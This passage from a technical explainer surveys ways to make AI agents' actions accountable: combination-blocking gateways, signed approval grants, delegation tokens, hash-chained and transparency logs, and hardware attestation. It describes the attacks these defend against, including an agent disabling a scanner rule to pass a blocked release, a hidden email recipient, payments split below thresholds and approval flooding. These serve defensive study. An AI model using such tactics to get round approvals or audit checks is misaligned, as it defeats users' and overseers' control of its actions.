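Receipts don't help against an agent that splits a harmful goal into steps that are each permitted. The agent from the earlier example, which switched off the scanner's strictest rule and then requested the release again, may have had permission for both actions. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the gateway records which types of action an agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. "Change scanner settings" and "deploy" could be one such combination.

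Muruaga proves that a gateway can prevent harmful outcomes by blocking forbidden pairs of actions, provided that every harmful outcome requires both actions of at least one pair and the gateway handles requests one at a time. Whichever of the two actions the agent attempts second, the gateway already has the other in its history and refuses. Longer forbidden sequences cover harm that takes three or more steps.

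The proof depends on X being complete, and Muruaga measured how much this matters. He used InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents, and assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker:

- With the complete list of pairs, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data.
- After he removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.
- Of 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list.

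An attack that Muruaga spread over two sessions also got through, because the gateway keeps no record of earlier sessions. With the protection in place, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of their legitimate tasks on another benchmark, AgentDojo, even with a simulated human approving the actions that needed approval. Checking combinations of actions is clearly better than checking each action alone, but somebody still has to think of the harmful combinations in advance.

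### A click and a grant

Some policies require a person's approval. In the simplest setup, the agent asks "Shall I send the report to your boss?" in its chat window, and the harness logs `approved: true` when the user replies "yes". This is weak evidence because the agent wrote the question and, if compromised, may be able to supply the answer too. The log entry also doesn't show which recipients or attachments the user agreed to.

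*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The second condition has a precedent in European payment rules, where the code that confirms an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

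A grant can meet both conditions. It is a permission that an authorisation server, the program that decides what an agent may do, issues for stated actions and arguments. In ASU, a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built for their tests, the process has four steps:

1. The gateway writes the requested tool call in a canonical form, stores it and computes its hash.
2. The user's phone shows a description that the gateway has built from the call itself. The agent can add an explanation, but the gateway labels it as untrusted.
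3. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the hash, using a private key that the agent can't reach.
4. The gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent has since submitted different arguments, the hashes differ and nothing runs.

Anyone with the user's public key can later verify which call the phone signed, but not whether the user saw an accurate description of it. The phone's signing component doesn't display what it signs, so the user depends on the gateway's approval page to describe the call accurately.

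*SUDP* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for passwords and other secrets. The user signs a grant for one operation, and a separate custodian uses the secret to carry it out, so the agent never holds a reusable credential.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the frameworks and libraries developers use to build agents, and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. Most store only an unsigned flag. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure it, someone could change an action after it was approved and before it ran.

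Another experiment tested how much the source of the description matters, using 15 language models as approvers. In one case the user had asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent added a stranger as a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's. Across 23 harmful requests, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the gateway's descriptions, mostly because these showed placeholder text where a real message would have been. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a human would notice the stranger's address.

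### Recording who delegated what

An approval shows that a person agreed to an action, but a reviewer may also need to know whether the agent was entitled to act for that person. If an agent logs in to a service with its user's credentials, the service records the user as the actor. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the agent can present its own credential and the user's token to the authorisation server, which issues a new token with the user and the agent in separate fields.

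South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller record made of three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from a login provider and identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token carries the user's signature and refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can give an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

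If another agent presented the delegation token as its own, its agent-ID token would have the wrong hash. In the release record, `user:mbauer` is only a name the gateway wrote down. If the record also included a hash of the delegation token, a reviewer could check that this person signed the delegation.

Stating the scope precisely is harder than signing it. South and colleagues suggest that users describe permissions in ordinary language, a language model translate them into formal rules, and the users check those rules. In their example, a user allows access to a project's folders except the financial ones, and the model's rules deny access to `financials2023`. Those rules might not cover a folder called `financials2024`, and a user who checks them in a hurry could easily miss that.

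Agents also delegate to other agents. In Muruaga's design, the gateway calculates what the next agent may do by combining two sets of limits, those of the delegating agent and those of the new agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Here R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations. The next agent gets only the permissions that appear in both sets and inherits every prohibition from either, so authority can never grow along the chain. Recording such a chain so that others can verify it is still difficult, and in April 2026 *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format for it.

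Withdrawing a delegation may not end access to an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, VERA, in which an agent that several parties share stays accessible as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. The record of an action therefore has to identify which authorisation the agent relied on.

A valid delegation doesn't show that the user currently wants anything done. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), Kodathala ties every tool call to the latest message that the user has authenticated with a secret key. He reconstructed nine cases from a study of misbehaving agents, and the full system blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments blocked four, because it couldn't distinguish the owner from someone who claimed to be the owner. The method gives outsiders weaker evidence than a signature would, since the gateway has the same secret key and could have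 produced the authentication code itself.

### Approving each action or a batch

Requiring a separate approval for every action gives the clearest record, but the approvals may not reflect real decisions. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them without reading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends three tiers. Low-risk actions go ahead and are logged, medium-risk ones trigger a notice and a short period for cancelling, such as 30 seconds, and high-risk ones wait for approval. If nobody responds to a medium-risk notice in time, the action should be recorded as "not cancelled" rather than "approved".

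A bounded grant covers a batch of similar actions with one approval. In ASU, the user can tick a box to allow further calls like the one on the screen. The gateway then fixes every argument at its approved value, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. Only the amount and free text can vary, up to a maximum amount and a maximum length. The grant also limits the number of uses and the total amount, and it expires. For example, a user could let an agent pay one supplier up to €500 at a time, at most ten times and at most €2,000 in total, within the next two hours.

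Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tries to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. When the approver read the requests but sometimes overlooked a changed address, the agent succeeded 20% of the time with individual approvals and never with grants. When the approver was careless and accepted 30% of requests unread, the agent succeeded 30% of the time with individual approvals and 70% with grants, because one careless approval also covered later uses. These rates depend on assumptions about how people behave, but the direction of the effects makes sense.

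Suppose an approver accepts 30% of requests unread and refuses every harmful request they do read. If an agent asks for 20 harmful payments one by one, an average of six get through. A single grant for all 20 has the same average, but either all 20 payments get through or none do. Batching is therefore safer only if people read one grant more carefully than they would read the twentieth prompt. The grant's total limit should be an amount the organisation can afford to lose.

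An agent might also split a large payment into amounts too small to need approval. To counter this, ASU's default policy requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, regardless of existing grants. Repeated approval requests are harder to stop. Flooding the simulated approver with them succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on how often the agent could ask.

Fixed lists are another way to avoid repeated approvals, but they can block legitimate actions. In Kodathala's test of aiAuthZ on banking tasks, a list of known payees helped block all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of tasks that the agents completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80%.

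A bounded grant seems reasonable for small payments to a known supplier. Releases are better approved one at a time, because each contains new code that nobody could have reviewed when approving an earlier one.

### Proving that an action meets a rule

In the procedures above, the gateway evaluates the policy, and an outsider who doubts the result has to repeat the evaluation with all the evidence. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a short mathematical proof to the action instead. The receiving system could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation.

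Gabbay first turns the rule into arithmetic, with 0 for "satisfied" and any positive number for "violated":

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- A comparison such as "a is at least b" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q.

No part can be negative, so a sum is zero only if all its parts are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one part is. The release policy then looks like this:

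V = (t − 1)² + f(c ≥ 80) + f(a ≥ 2) + u² + k² + h²

In this formula, t is 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise, c is the percentage of code exercised, a is the number of approvals, u is the number of unresolved comments, and k and h are the numbers of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The function f is 0 if the comparison holds and 1 otherwise. A release that has three unresolved comments but meets every other condition has V = 3² = 9, so it violates the policy. No term can be negative, so excellent test results can't offset the comments.

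A cryptographic proof system would then produce a certificate showing that V is zero, and some of the values could stay private. The certificate would also identify the policy, the action and the key for checking the proof.

Gabbay proves that the translation is faithful, meaning that the result is zero exactly when the rule holds. In one of his small examples, a table correctly states that 2² = 4 but fails the check because it omits the step 2¹ = 2, from which the result should follow. The certificate has to include the derivation as well as the correct answer. The cryptographic implementation is still to come, so there are no measurements of how long a real certificate would take to produce.

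Certificates still need attesters. If the agent could choose the private values freely, it could enter 100% for test coverage and prove that V is zero, so the formula would also have to check the test pipeline's signature on that number. Gabbay stresses that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one, or that the program that translates it into arithmetic is free of bugs.

#### Keeping the evidence private

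Sometimes the party checking a permission shouldn't see the facts behind it. A company's agent might need to show a supplier that an order is within its spending limit without revealing the limit. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible, since it convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a working prototype. The agent proves three things at once:

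1. It knows the secret key behind its public identifier.
2. Its plan matches a published hash.
3. Its private attributes and the plan satisfy the policy.

The gateway receives the identifier, the hash of the plan, a one-time number, a timestamp and the proof. It doesn't receive the attributes or the plan itself. The gateway refuses the request if the number has appeared before or the timestamp is outside the permitted window.

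In 20 runs, producing the 805-byte proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, both including software startup. That is fast enough for a release, but these figures come from one small policy, and proofs for more complex policies take longer to produce. The prototype doesn't yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request or name the version of the policy. Changing the policy also requires rebuilding the program that produces the proofs.

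A more serious gap is that none of the three published conditions requires anyone to vouch for the private attributes. An agent could invent a spending limit and correctly prove that it satisfies the policy. A usable version would have to prove that a trusted party signed the attributes, without revealing the attributes or the signature.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise that even a sound proof of authorisation doesn't show that the agent carried out the authorised plan. The gateway's record of a permission has the same limitation. Showing what the agent did requires evidence from the moment of execution, such as a signed receipt from the system that acted or an attestation from its hardware. A gateway that executes the stored call itself, as ASU does, largely avoids the problem for actions that go through it.

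## Linking records so that later changes show

Signed permissions and receipts help in a dispute only if nobody can remove or replace them unnoticed. A signature protects only the record it covers, so if someone deletes a whole record, the signatures on the others remain valid. A hash chain makes some of these changes detectable because each record's hash depends on the record before it.

### A chain of four records

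In aiAuthZ, Kodathala computes each hash from the previous hash, a sequence number and the record in canonical form:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

H is the hash function SHA-256, i is the sequence number, rᵢ is the record, and ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value such as a row of zeros. Here is the release with the switched-off scanner rule as a chain, with invented four-character hashes:

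| i | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gateway refuses the release because the scan failed | 0000 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | Agent switches off the scanner's strictest rule | 3fa2 | 91c7 |
| 3 | Gateway allows the release | 91c7 | 5be0 |
| 4 | Deployment finishes | 5be0 | d816 |

Suppose the operator wants to hide what happened and rewrites record 2 as "Agent updates the scanner".

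1. If the operator changes only the text, a verifier who recomputes the hash of record 2 gets 20ad instead of 91c7. The check fails at record 2.
2. If the operator also replaces the stored hash with 20ad, record 2 passes. But record 3 still gives 91c7 as its previous hash, so the check fails there.
3. If the operator recomputes every hash from record 2 onwards, the chain becomes 3fa2, 20ad, 7c44, e95b. All the hashes and links match, and the altered chain passes.

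Step 3 is a resealing attack, and it is quick because a computer can calculate millions of hashes in seconds. If the records are signed, the attacker also needs the signing key. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens genome designs in work with AI agents, defends against it similarly by including a secret key in the hash calculation. Either method stops an intruder who can write to the database but doesn't have the key, but not an operator who has both write access and the key.

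Cutting off the end of a chain is even easier. If the operator deletes record 4, the last in the chain, the first three still form a valid chain because none of them refers to it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials, and the hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. The other 11.8% had removed the last record. This detection rate doesn't apply to a dishonest operator, who wouldn't pick a record at random. It also depends on the length of the log, since a random deletion from n records hits the last one with probability 1/n, and 11.8% corresponds to logs of only eight or nine records.

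### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is the number of records in a chain and its latest hash, and someone other than the chain's writer has to hold it. Suppose a customer received the checkpoint "4 records, d816" on the evening of the release. If the operator presents the resealed chain the next morning, the customer can see that the history has changed because the fourth hash is e95b. If the operator presents the shortened chain, the customer can see that it has three records instead of four. With these checkpoints, Tallam's detection rate rose to 100%.

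The customer doesn't need to have seen any of the records, but can't tell from this checkpoint which of the four the operator changed. If the chain has since grown to 50 records, the customer recomputes the hashes up to record 4 and compares the last one with d816.

A checkpoint protects only the records it covers, so the operator can still rewrite everything added since the last one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore calls for a checkpoint after every privileged action in a high-risk setting, but only one per mission in a low-risk simulator. With hourly checkpoints, an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would have about 80 unprotected records just before each checkpoint. If nobody recorded an action, the chain and its checkpoints still verify, as Zhao proves.

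### Short proofs for long logs

To confirm that the latest hash of a million-record chain covers record 3, a verifier has to recompute almost the whole chain. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. For a log of eight records, the operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which is called the root:

- Eight hashes, one per record: H₁ to H₈
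- Four hashes of pairs: H₁₋₂, H₃₋₄, H₅₋₆, H₇₋₈
- Two hashes of those: H₁₋₄, H₅₋₈
- The root: H₁₋₈

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies H₄, H₁₋₂ and H₅₋₈. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with H₄ to get H₃₋₄, combines that with H₁₋₂ to get H₁₋₄, and combines that with H₅₋₈. If the final hash equals the root in the verifier's checkpoint, the record is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

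The same tree can prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the verifier holds the root from when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈. Combining the first two must give the old root. The verifier then combines H₅₋₆ with H₇₋₈, and combines H₁₋₄ with the result. This must give the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first six records, at least one of the two comparisons would fail. This proof also stays short as the log gets longer.

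*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, traces these ideas to work done long before AI agents. Haber and Stornetta timestamped documents by linking their hashes, Crosby and Wallach designed trees with both kinds of short proof, and Certificate Transparency applied the approach to the certificates that identify websites across the internet. A log that can give outsiders both kinds of proof is called a transparency log.

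### One log, two versions

The operator of a transparency log could show different versions of it to different readers. For example, the regulator might get a version in which the agent switched off the scanner's rule, and the customer one in which it didn't. Each version has its own root and valid proofs, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. Together, they can compare their checkpoints, which give the log's root and number of records and are signed by the operator. If two checkpoints have the same number of records but different roots, they prove that the operator kept two versions.

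Readers rarely know each other, so somebody has to organise how they compare checkpoints. According to *NovaFabric*, Certificate Transparency called for readers to exchange checkpoints but left the method to later work. Syta and colleagues supplied a method in which independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before readers accept it. *NovaFabric* uses this method for its own logs.

Typically, each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed. Before signing a new one, it asks the operator to prove that the log has only grown since then, and it refuses to sign if the proof fails. Suppose readers require signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, but one dishonest witness is enough to defeat this rule. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs three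 dishonest witnesses to get both versions signed.

### SCITT, a standard for registering signed statements

In June 2026 the IETF published a general standard for such logs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in which the makers of signed statements register them with a transparency service. The standard focuses on statements about software, such as scan results, release approvals and deployment records, but it can carry other kinds too. For the release record, registration would go like this:

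1. The company that runs the gateway signs the record and submits it.
2. The transparency service authenticates the submitter and checks the signature against keys it trusts.
3. The service applies its registration policy. It must publish this policy in the log as well, so that auditors can repeat the check.
4. The service adds the record to the log.
5. The service returns a signed proof that the record is in the log. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, the word many agent formats use for the evidence record itself.

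The company can attach the proof to the record, and anyone who has the service's public key can check the proof offline. If the record is confidential, the company can register its hash instead.

A company can register some statements and hold back others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement without a proof from a service they trust. Readers also can't assume that statements were signed in the order they appear in the log. The standard requires the service to keep a single version of the log for everyone but makes proofs of growth optional, so readers may still need witnesses to check that it does. In July 2026, the IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed the standard way for programs to submit statements as awaiting publication.

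#### Applying SCITT to agent records

At least two Internet-Drafts adapt SCITT for agents. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, gives the more careful account of what can go wrong in a chain, and lists six failures. In each of them, every record can have a correct hash and a valid signature of its own, so a verifier has to compare the records with one another:

| Failure | What the verifier finds | Possible cause |
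| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken link | A previous hash doesn't match the record before | Someone altered the chain |
| Duplicate number | Two records have the same sequence number | A harmless repeat, or two competing histories |
| Gap | The numbers don't run from 0 without interruption | Someone removed or withheld a record |
| Mixed chains | Records give different chain names | Someone spliced two genuine chains |
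| Mixed customers | Records belong to different customer accounts | Someone spliced two genuine histories |
| Changed key | One agent's records name different signing keys | Someone else added records in the agent's name |

The last check catches an attacker who uses a key that the verifier trusts to add records to another agent's chain, but not one who adds them under a new agent name. It also prevents an agent from changing its key partway through a chain, so the operator has to start a new chain whenever it replaces a key. The other draft, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), requires a new key at least once a year and a record of the change in the chain itself, which seems better for an agent that runs for years.

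Toraman has the verifier report a mismatch with a checkpoint separately from the six failures, because anyone could forge a checkpoint to make an honest chain look shortened. A verifier that can't authenticate a checkpoint must leave open whether records are missing. Even an authentic signature may not be enough, because someone whose key the verifier trusts for another purpose could delete the latest records and sign a checkpoint for what remains. To prevent this, the verifier needs a list of the keys that each agent may use.

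Toraman's own software detects all six failures, but it wrongly reports a conflict if a chain has only grown since the checkpoint. It also doesn't yet produce the fields that SCITT requires for registration. As of August 2026, no one had published a reproducible demonstration of registering these records with an outside service.

In a draft, Emirdag assigns the log to an "evidence custodian", a party with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent, suppress or change records in ways that readers who rely on that custodian alone would not detect. Witnesses would at least make it harder to change records later.

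### Anchoring to a blockchain

A blockchain is a log that many computers maintain together, so no single party can easily rewrite it. To anchor a chain, the operator writes its latest hash or a Merkle root to the blockchain as a public, timestamped checkpoint. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that anchoring shows only that the record existed by the time the blockchain confirmed the hash. The action could have happened much earlier. If several agents anchor their records separately, the order on the blockchain may depend on fees and network delays, so the records still need their own sequence numbers.

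Anchoring is slow and costs money, because public blockchains typically take a while to confirm a transaction and charge a fee for each one. Merkle trees reduce the fee per record, since a single root can cover a million records while the operator stores the individual proofs elsewhere. Brömme suggests anchoring important events such as human approvals immediately and routine messages in periodic batches, but reports no measurements of cost or speed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes anchoring batches in the background, with a target of less than a millisecond added per event. The agent doesn't have to wait, but its newest records have no outside protection until the blockchain confirms them.

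A blockchain is probably unnecessary for a company with a few known customers. The company can email its checkpoints to each customer, and customers who keep them get much the same protection against resealing as a blockchain would give. A blockchain is more useful if the parties can't agree on who should hold the checkpoints, or if nobody knows yet who will need them.

An agent can also act on a blockchain directly, for example by voting on a proposal in an organisation that makes its decisions there. The blockchain then records the vote without any separate anchoring. But the entry identifies only the key that signed the vote, and a person or a program could have used that key. Evidence that an agent cast the vote, and that a policy allowed it, has to come from elsewhere.

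### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

People can ask a company to delete their personal data, and privacy law may oblige it to do so. If the company deleted the whole record, the chain would break. The way around this is to have the chain cover a hash of the personal data rather than the data itself. Kodathala does this in aiAuthZ:

1. The gateway encrypts the sensitive content, such as messages, arguments and results, and stores it next to the record.
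2. The record's own hash covers a hash of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted content.
3. To erase the data, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry about the erasure to the chain.
4. A verifier can still recompute every link, because all the hashes remain in place.

Clearing the content doesn't remove copies in old backups. Destroying the encryption key would make every copy unreadable, but in aiAuthZ a single master key protects all the sensitive content, so destroying it would erase everyone's data. To erase one person's data this way, a gateway would need a separate key for each person. Names also have to stay out of the fields that the chain covers directly, because removing them later would break a link.

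The remaining hash can expose an erased value that is easy to guess, like the payment amount discussed earlier. Toraman allows a keyed hash for such values. Destroying the key stops anyone from testing guesses against the hash, but also from proving what the value was. Emirdag's draft protects these values less well, because the record keeps an ordinary SHA-256 hash of any value the operator removes before signing, even payment data. Hashes of single values are especially unsuitable for a public blockchain because the operator can't remove them from it.

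Erasure also destroys evidence. A reviewer can still see that the agent sent an email and that the gateway allowed it, but can no longer check whether the email followed a rule about who may receive it. If the gateway records the result of that check separately, the result survives. For old records that an organisation wants to delete entirely, Tallam offers two options: either keep their Merkle roots and proofs, or accept a date before which nobody can verify the chain.

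### Joining the chains of several agents

Agents working at the same time would have to queue to write to a single chain, because each record needs the hash of the one before. Emirdag therefore gives each agent its own chain. Optional fields in each record identify the parent record that led to the action and the workflow the action belongs to. If the release agent asks a test agent to run the tests, the test agent's record can include the identifier of the release agent's record.

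An identifier doesn't fix what the parent record contained. If the release agent's operator alters a record and reseals its chain with the same identifiers, the test agent's record will point to the altered version. The test agent's record should include the parent record's hash, as in Brömme's example of linked events. If two companies run the agents, each company's chain then holds checkpoints of the other's. The release company can't reseal the records up to a checkpoint without creating a mismatch with a chain it doesn't control.

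Hash links show that one record came after another, but not that one action caused the other. They also don't show the order of unconnected actions. If that order matters, Brömme recommends sending all events through one component that assigns the sequence numbers, which brings back some of the queueing. Toraman's format allows several agents in one chain, but a checkpoint signed by the agent that started the chain doesn't attest to the other agents' latest records.

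Links are useful even if some of the records are missing, because a reviewer can see which ones to ask for. Tallam tested this on 1,000 synthetic workflows by reconstructing what the agents might have done from only part of the records. The reconstruction never ruled out an action that had taken place. Tallam considers doing the same across several organisations an unsolved problem, because each has its own rules on access and on how long to keep records. If one company deletes its records after a year and its partner keeps them for seven, many of the partner's links will lead to records that nobody can produce.

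## Attesting to the machine and software that ran the agent

A hash chain protects a record after a program has written it, but it doesn't show which program wrote it. Remote attestation can reveal that someone altered the harness before it started. The machine measures its software as it loads, a chip signs the measurements, and a remote party checks whether they match the software the operator claims to run.

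### From power-on to a decision

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the IETF's general model for this. It defines roles and messages but no particular protocol. For the machine that runs the release gateway, the process could go like this:

1. The suppliers of the software publish the hashes of the correct versions. These are the reference values.
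2. When the machine starts, code in its read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system, which can in turn hash the gateway. Each hash is a measurement.
3. A security chip stores the measurements and signs them on request, with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is a quote.
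4. A verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the reference values and signs its own result.
5. A relying party, such as a customer, uses that result to decide whether to trust the machine.

A common type of security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), combines measurements in much the same way as a hash chain:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose the bootloader, operating system and gateway bring the stored value to 3b92, and an altered gateway brings it to c605. The altered gateway can add more measurements, but it can't get back to 3b92 without restarting the machine. The TPM relies on other components to supply the measurements, so they can be trusted only if the code that runs first can be trusted. Nothing measures that code, so the verifier relies on a signed statement from the manufacturer, called an endorsement, that vouches for it. The manufacturer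 also certifies that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

A relying party can forward the quote to a verifier, or the machine can get a result from the verifier and show it to many relying parties, like a passport. The passport arrangement is better if the operator wants to keep details private, because a quote can reveal that the machine runs outdated software that an attacker could exploit.

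A quote from last week still has a valid signature after someone replaces the gateway. To prevent its reuse, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random value, which the chip includes in the message it signs, so an old quote contains the wrong nonce. Signed timestamps also work, but they require a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. Alternatively, a central service can send everyone a new identifier at regular intervals.

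The nonce shows the signature is recent, but the measurements may date from the machine's startup weeks earlier. If an attacker has since taken over the running gateway through a software flaw, the measurements will still match. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation is well established at launch but remains largely undefined during operation.

### What a trusted execution environment isolates

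A trusted execution environment uses hardware to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, which stops an administrator from reading or changing the program's memory while it runs. Measurements alone don't prevent this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an environment that covers both an Intel processor and NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of a model's calculations. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host operating system never has. The hardware also encrypts data moving between the chips. A remote party checks one quote for the software and another for the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed.

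This could also prevent the operator from resealing a chain. The operator can't get altered records signed if the gateway creates its key inside the protected environment and never releases it, and if the measured software doesn't sign arbitrary records the operator supplies. The operator can still delete the newest records or restore an old copy of the database, so outsiders need checkpoints.

### Binding the machine to the action

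A genuine quote could come from one machine and a false action record from another. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes binding the record to the quote. The software hashes the outcome of the action and combines this hash with the verifier's nonce. The chip then signs the combination together with the measurements. If someone later substitutes another outcome, it will not match the quote.

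Sokolov tested this with a program that imitates a TPM:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correct measurements and a fresh nonce | "Attested" |
| A different measurement for the model | "Contested" |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | "Expired" |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The test shows that the procedure works, but Sokolov acknowledges that it does not show how well a real chip would resist attack. The test also used a stand-in value for the model's measurement instead of the hash of a real model.

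A reviewer who sends a nonce the next morning gets a quote about the machine's state that morning, not at 21:14 the night before. The verifier therefore has to take part around the time of the action, and the record has to preserve the verifier's result. Sokolov suggests storing the result's identifier and hash in the action record.

A reviewer needs both kinds of evidence because they catch different faults:

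| | Authorised action | Unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Genuine platform** | Neither shows a fault | The action record shows that the authorisation is missing or invalid |
| **Altered platform** | The quote shows the alteration, although the action record looks clean | The quote shows the alteration, but the action record may contain a false approval |

For example, two reviewers might approve a release while the operator secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it promised. The approvals are valid, and only the measurement of the model reveals the swap. Conversely, an unaltered gateway that logs violations without blocking them might let through a release with only one approval. All the measurements match, but the missing approval is visible in the action record.

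Sokolov's test covered only authorised actions. The action record and the policy alone determine whether an action counts as authorised. This seems risky when the platform has been altered, because the altered software could have written the record. In that case, a reviewer should accept only approvals signed outside the platform, such as on a reviewer's phone.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification that combines hardware attestation with a record of what an agent did. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in August. The first version, *TRACE v0.1*, is a developer preview that may still change in incompatible ways. Its sample record for a payments agent has these main parts:

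| Part | Content | What a reviewer still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Evidence of who computed the hash |
| Runtime | Type of chip and measurement of the software | The reference value |
| Policy | Hash, version and whether the system enforced it | The rules themselves |
| Data class | "Confidential" | The basis for this label |
| Tool transcript | One hash and the number of calls, here three | The calls and their arguments |
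| Build | Hash and origin of the software | Trust in the build system |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result and address | Trust in that verifier |

The record also contains a public key and a link to an entry in a transparency log. It covers three tool calls, so it describes part of a run more than a single decision. The sample has no field for an approval or the person who set the task. A reviewer checking whether two people approved a release would have to look in the transcript or a separate evidence record.

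*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that could hold such a transcript, with messages, tool calls and any available reasoning. The format is designed to fit into RATS evidence. Its first goal is to assure readers that the record matches the actual conversation, but this also requires trustworthy software to write the record. This version of the draft was due to expire on 29 August 2026.

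The model field in the TRACE sample names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights, while the runtime field describes a protected AMD processor. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so an ordinary customer's machine can't hash them. The hash would have to come from Anthropic or another party with access to the weights. Without an attestation from such a party, the model field isn't independently verifiable, though *TRACE v0.1* describes each field that way.

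#### Who supports it and who uses it

The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as TRACE's developers. TII (2026) lists Microsoft as a supporter, not a founding collaborator. Most of the backers have a commercial interest in its success:

- AMD and Intel sell processors with the isolation features that TRACE relies on.
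- OPAQUE sells software for running AI on confidential data, and its chief platform officer leads the work on TRACE.
- Microsoft is among the companies building confidential services for running language models, according to *OTRO* (2026).
- TII has supplied cryptographic technology that OPAQUE acquired.

These interests are a reason to look for outside reviews, though they don't make the format wrong. Moving TRACE to the Linux Foundation should make it harder for OPAQUE to change the rules alone.

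There is little evidence of adoption so far. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library again for every build, so the number of organisations using it may be far smaller. Neither the foundation's announcement nor OPAQUE's (2026) names an organisation that uses TRACE in production. TII plans to test TRACE as a reference deployment.

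Both announcements said that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its report after learning that the two organisations had removed all mentions of the coalition, so it is unclear who will host the work.

### Which model produced the output

An operator might replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, or compress it to save memory. Measuring the gateway wouldn't reveal either change if the model runs in a separate program. There are three main ways to check the model itself.

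#### Measuring the weights

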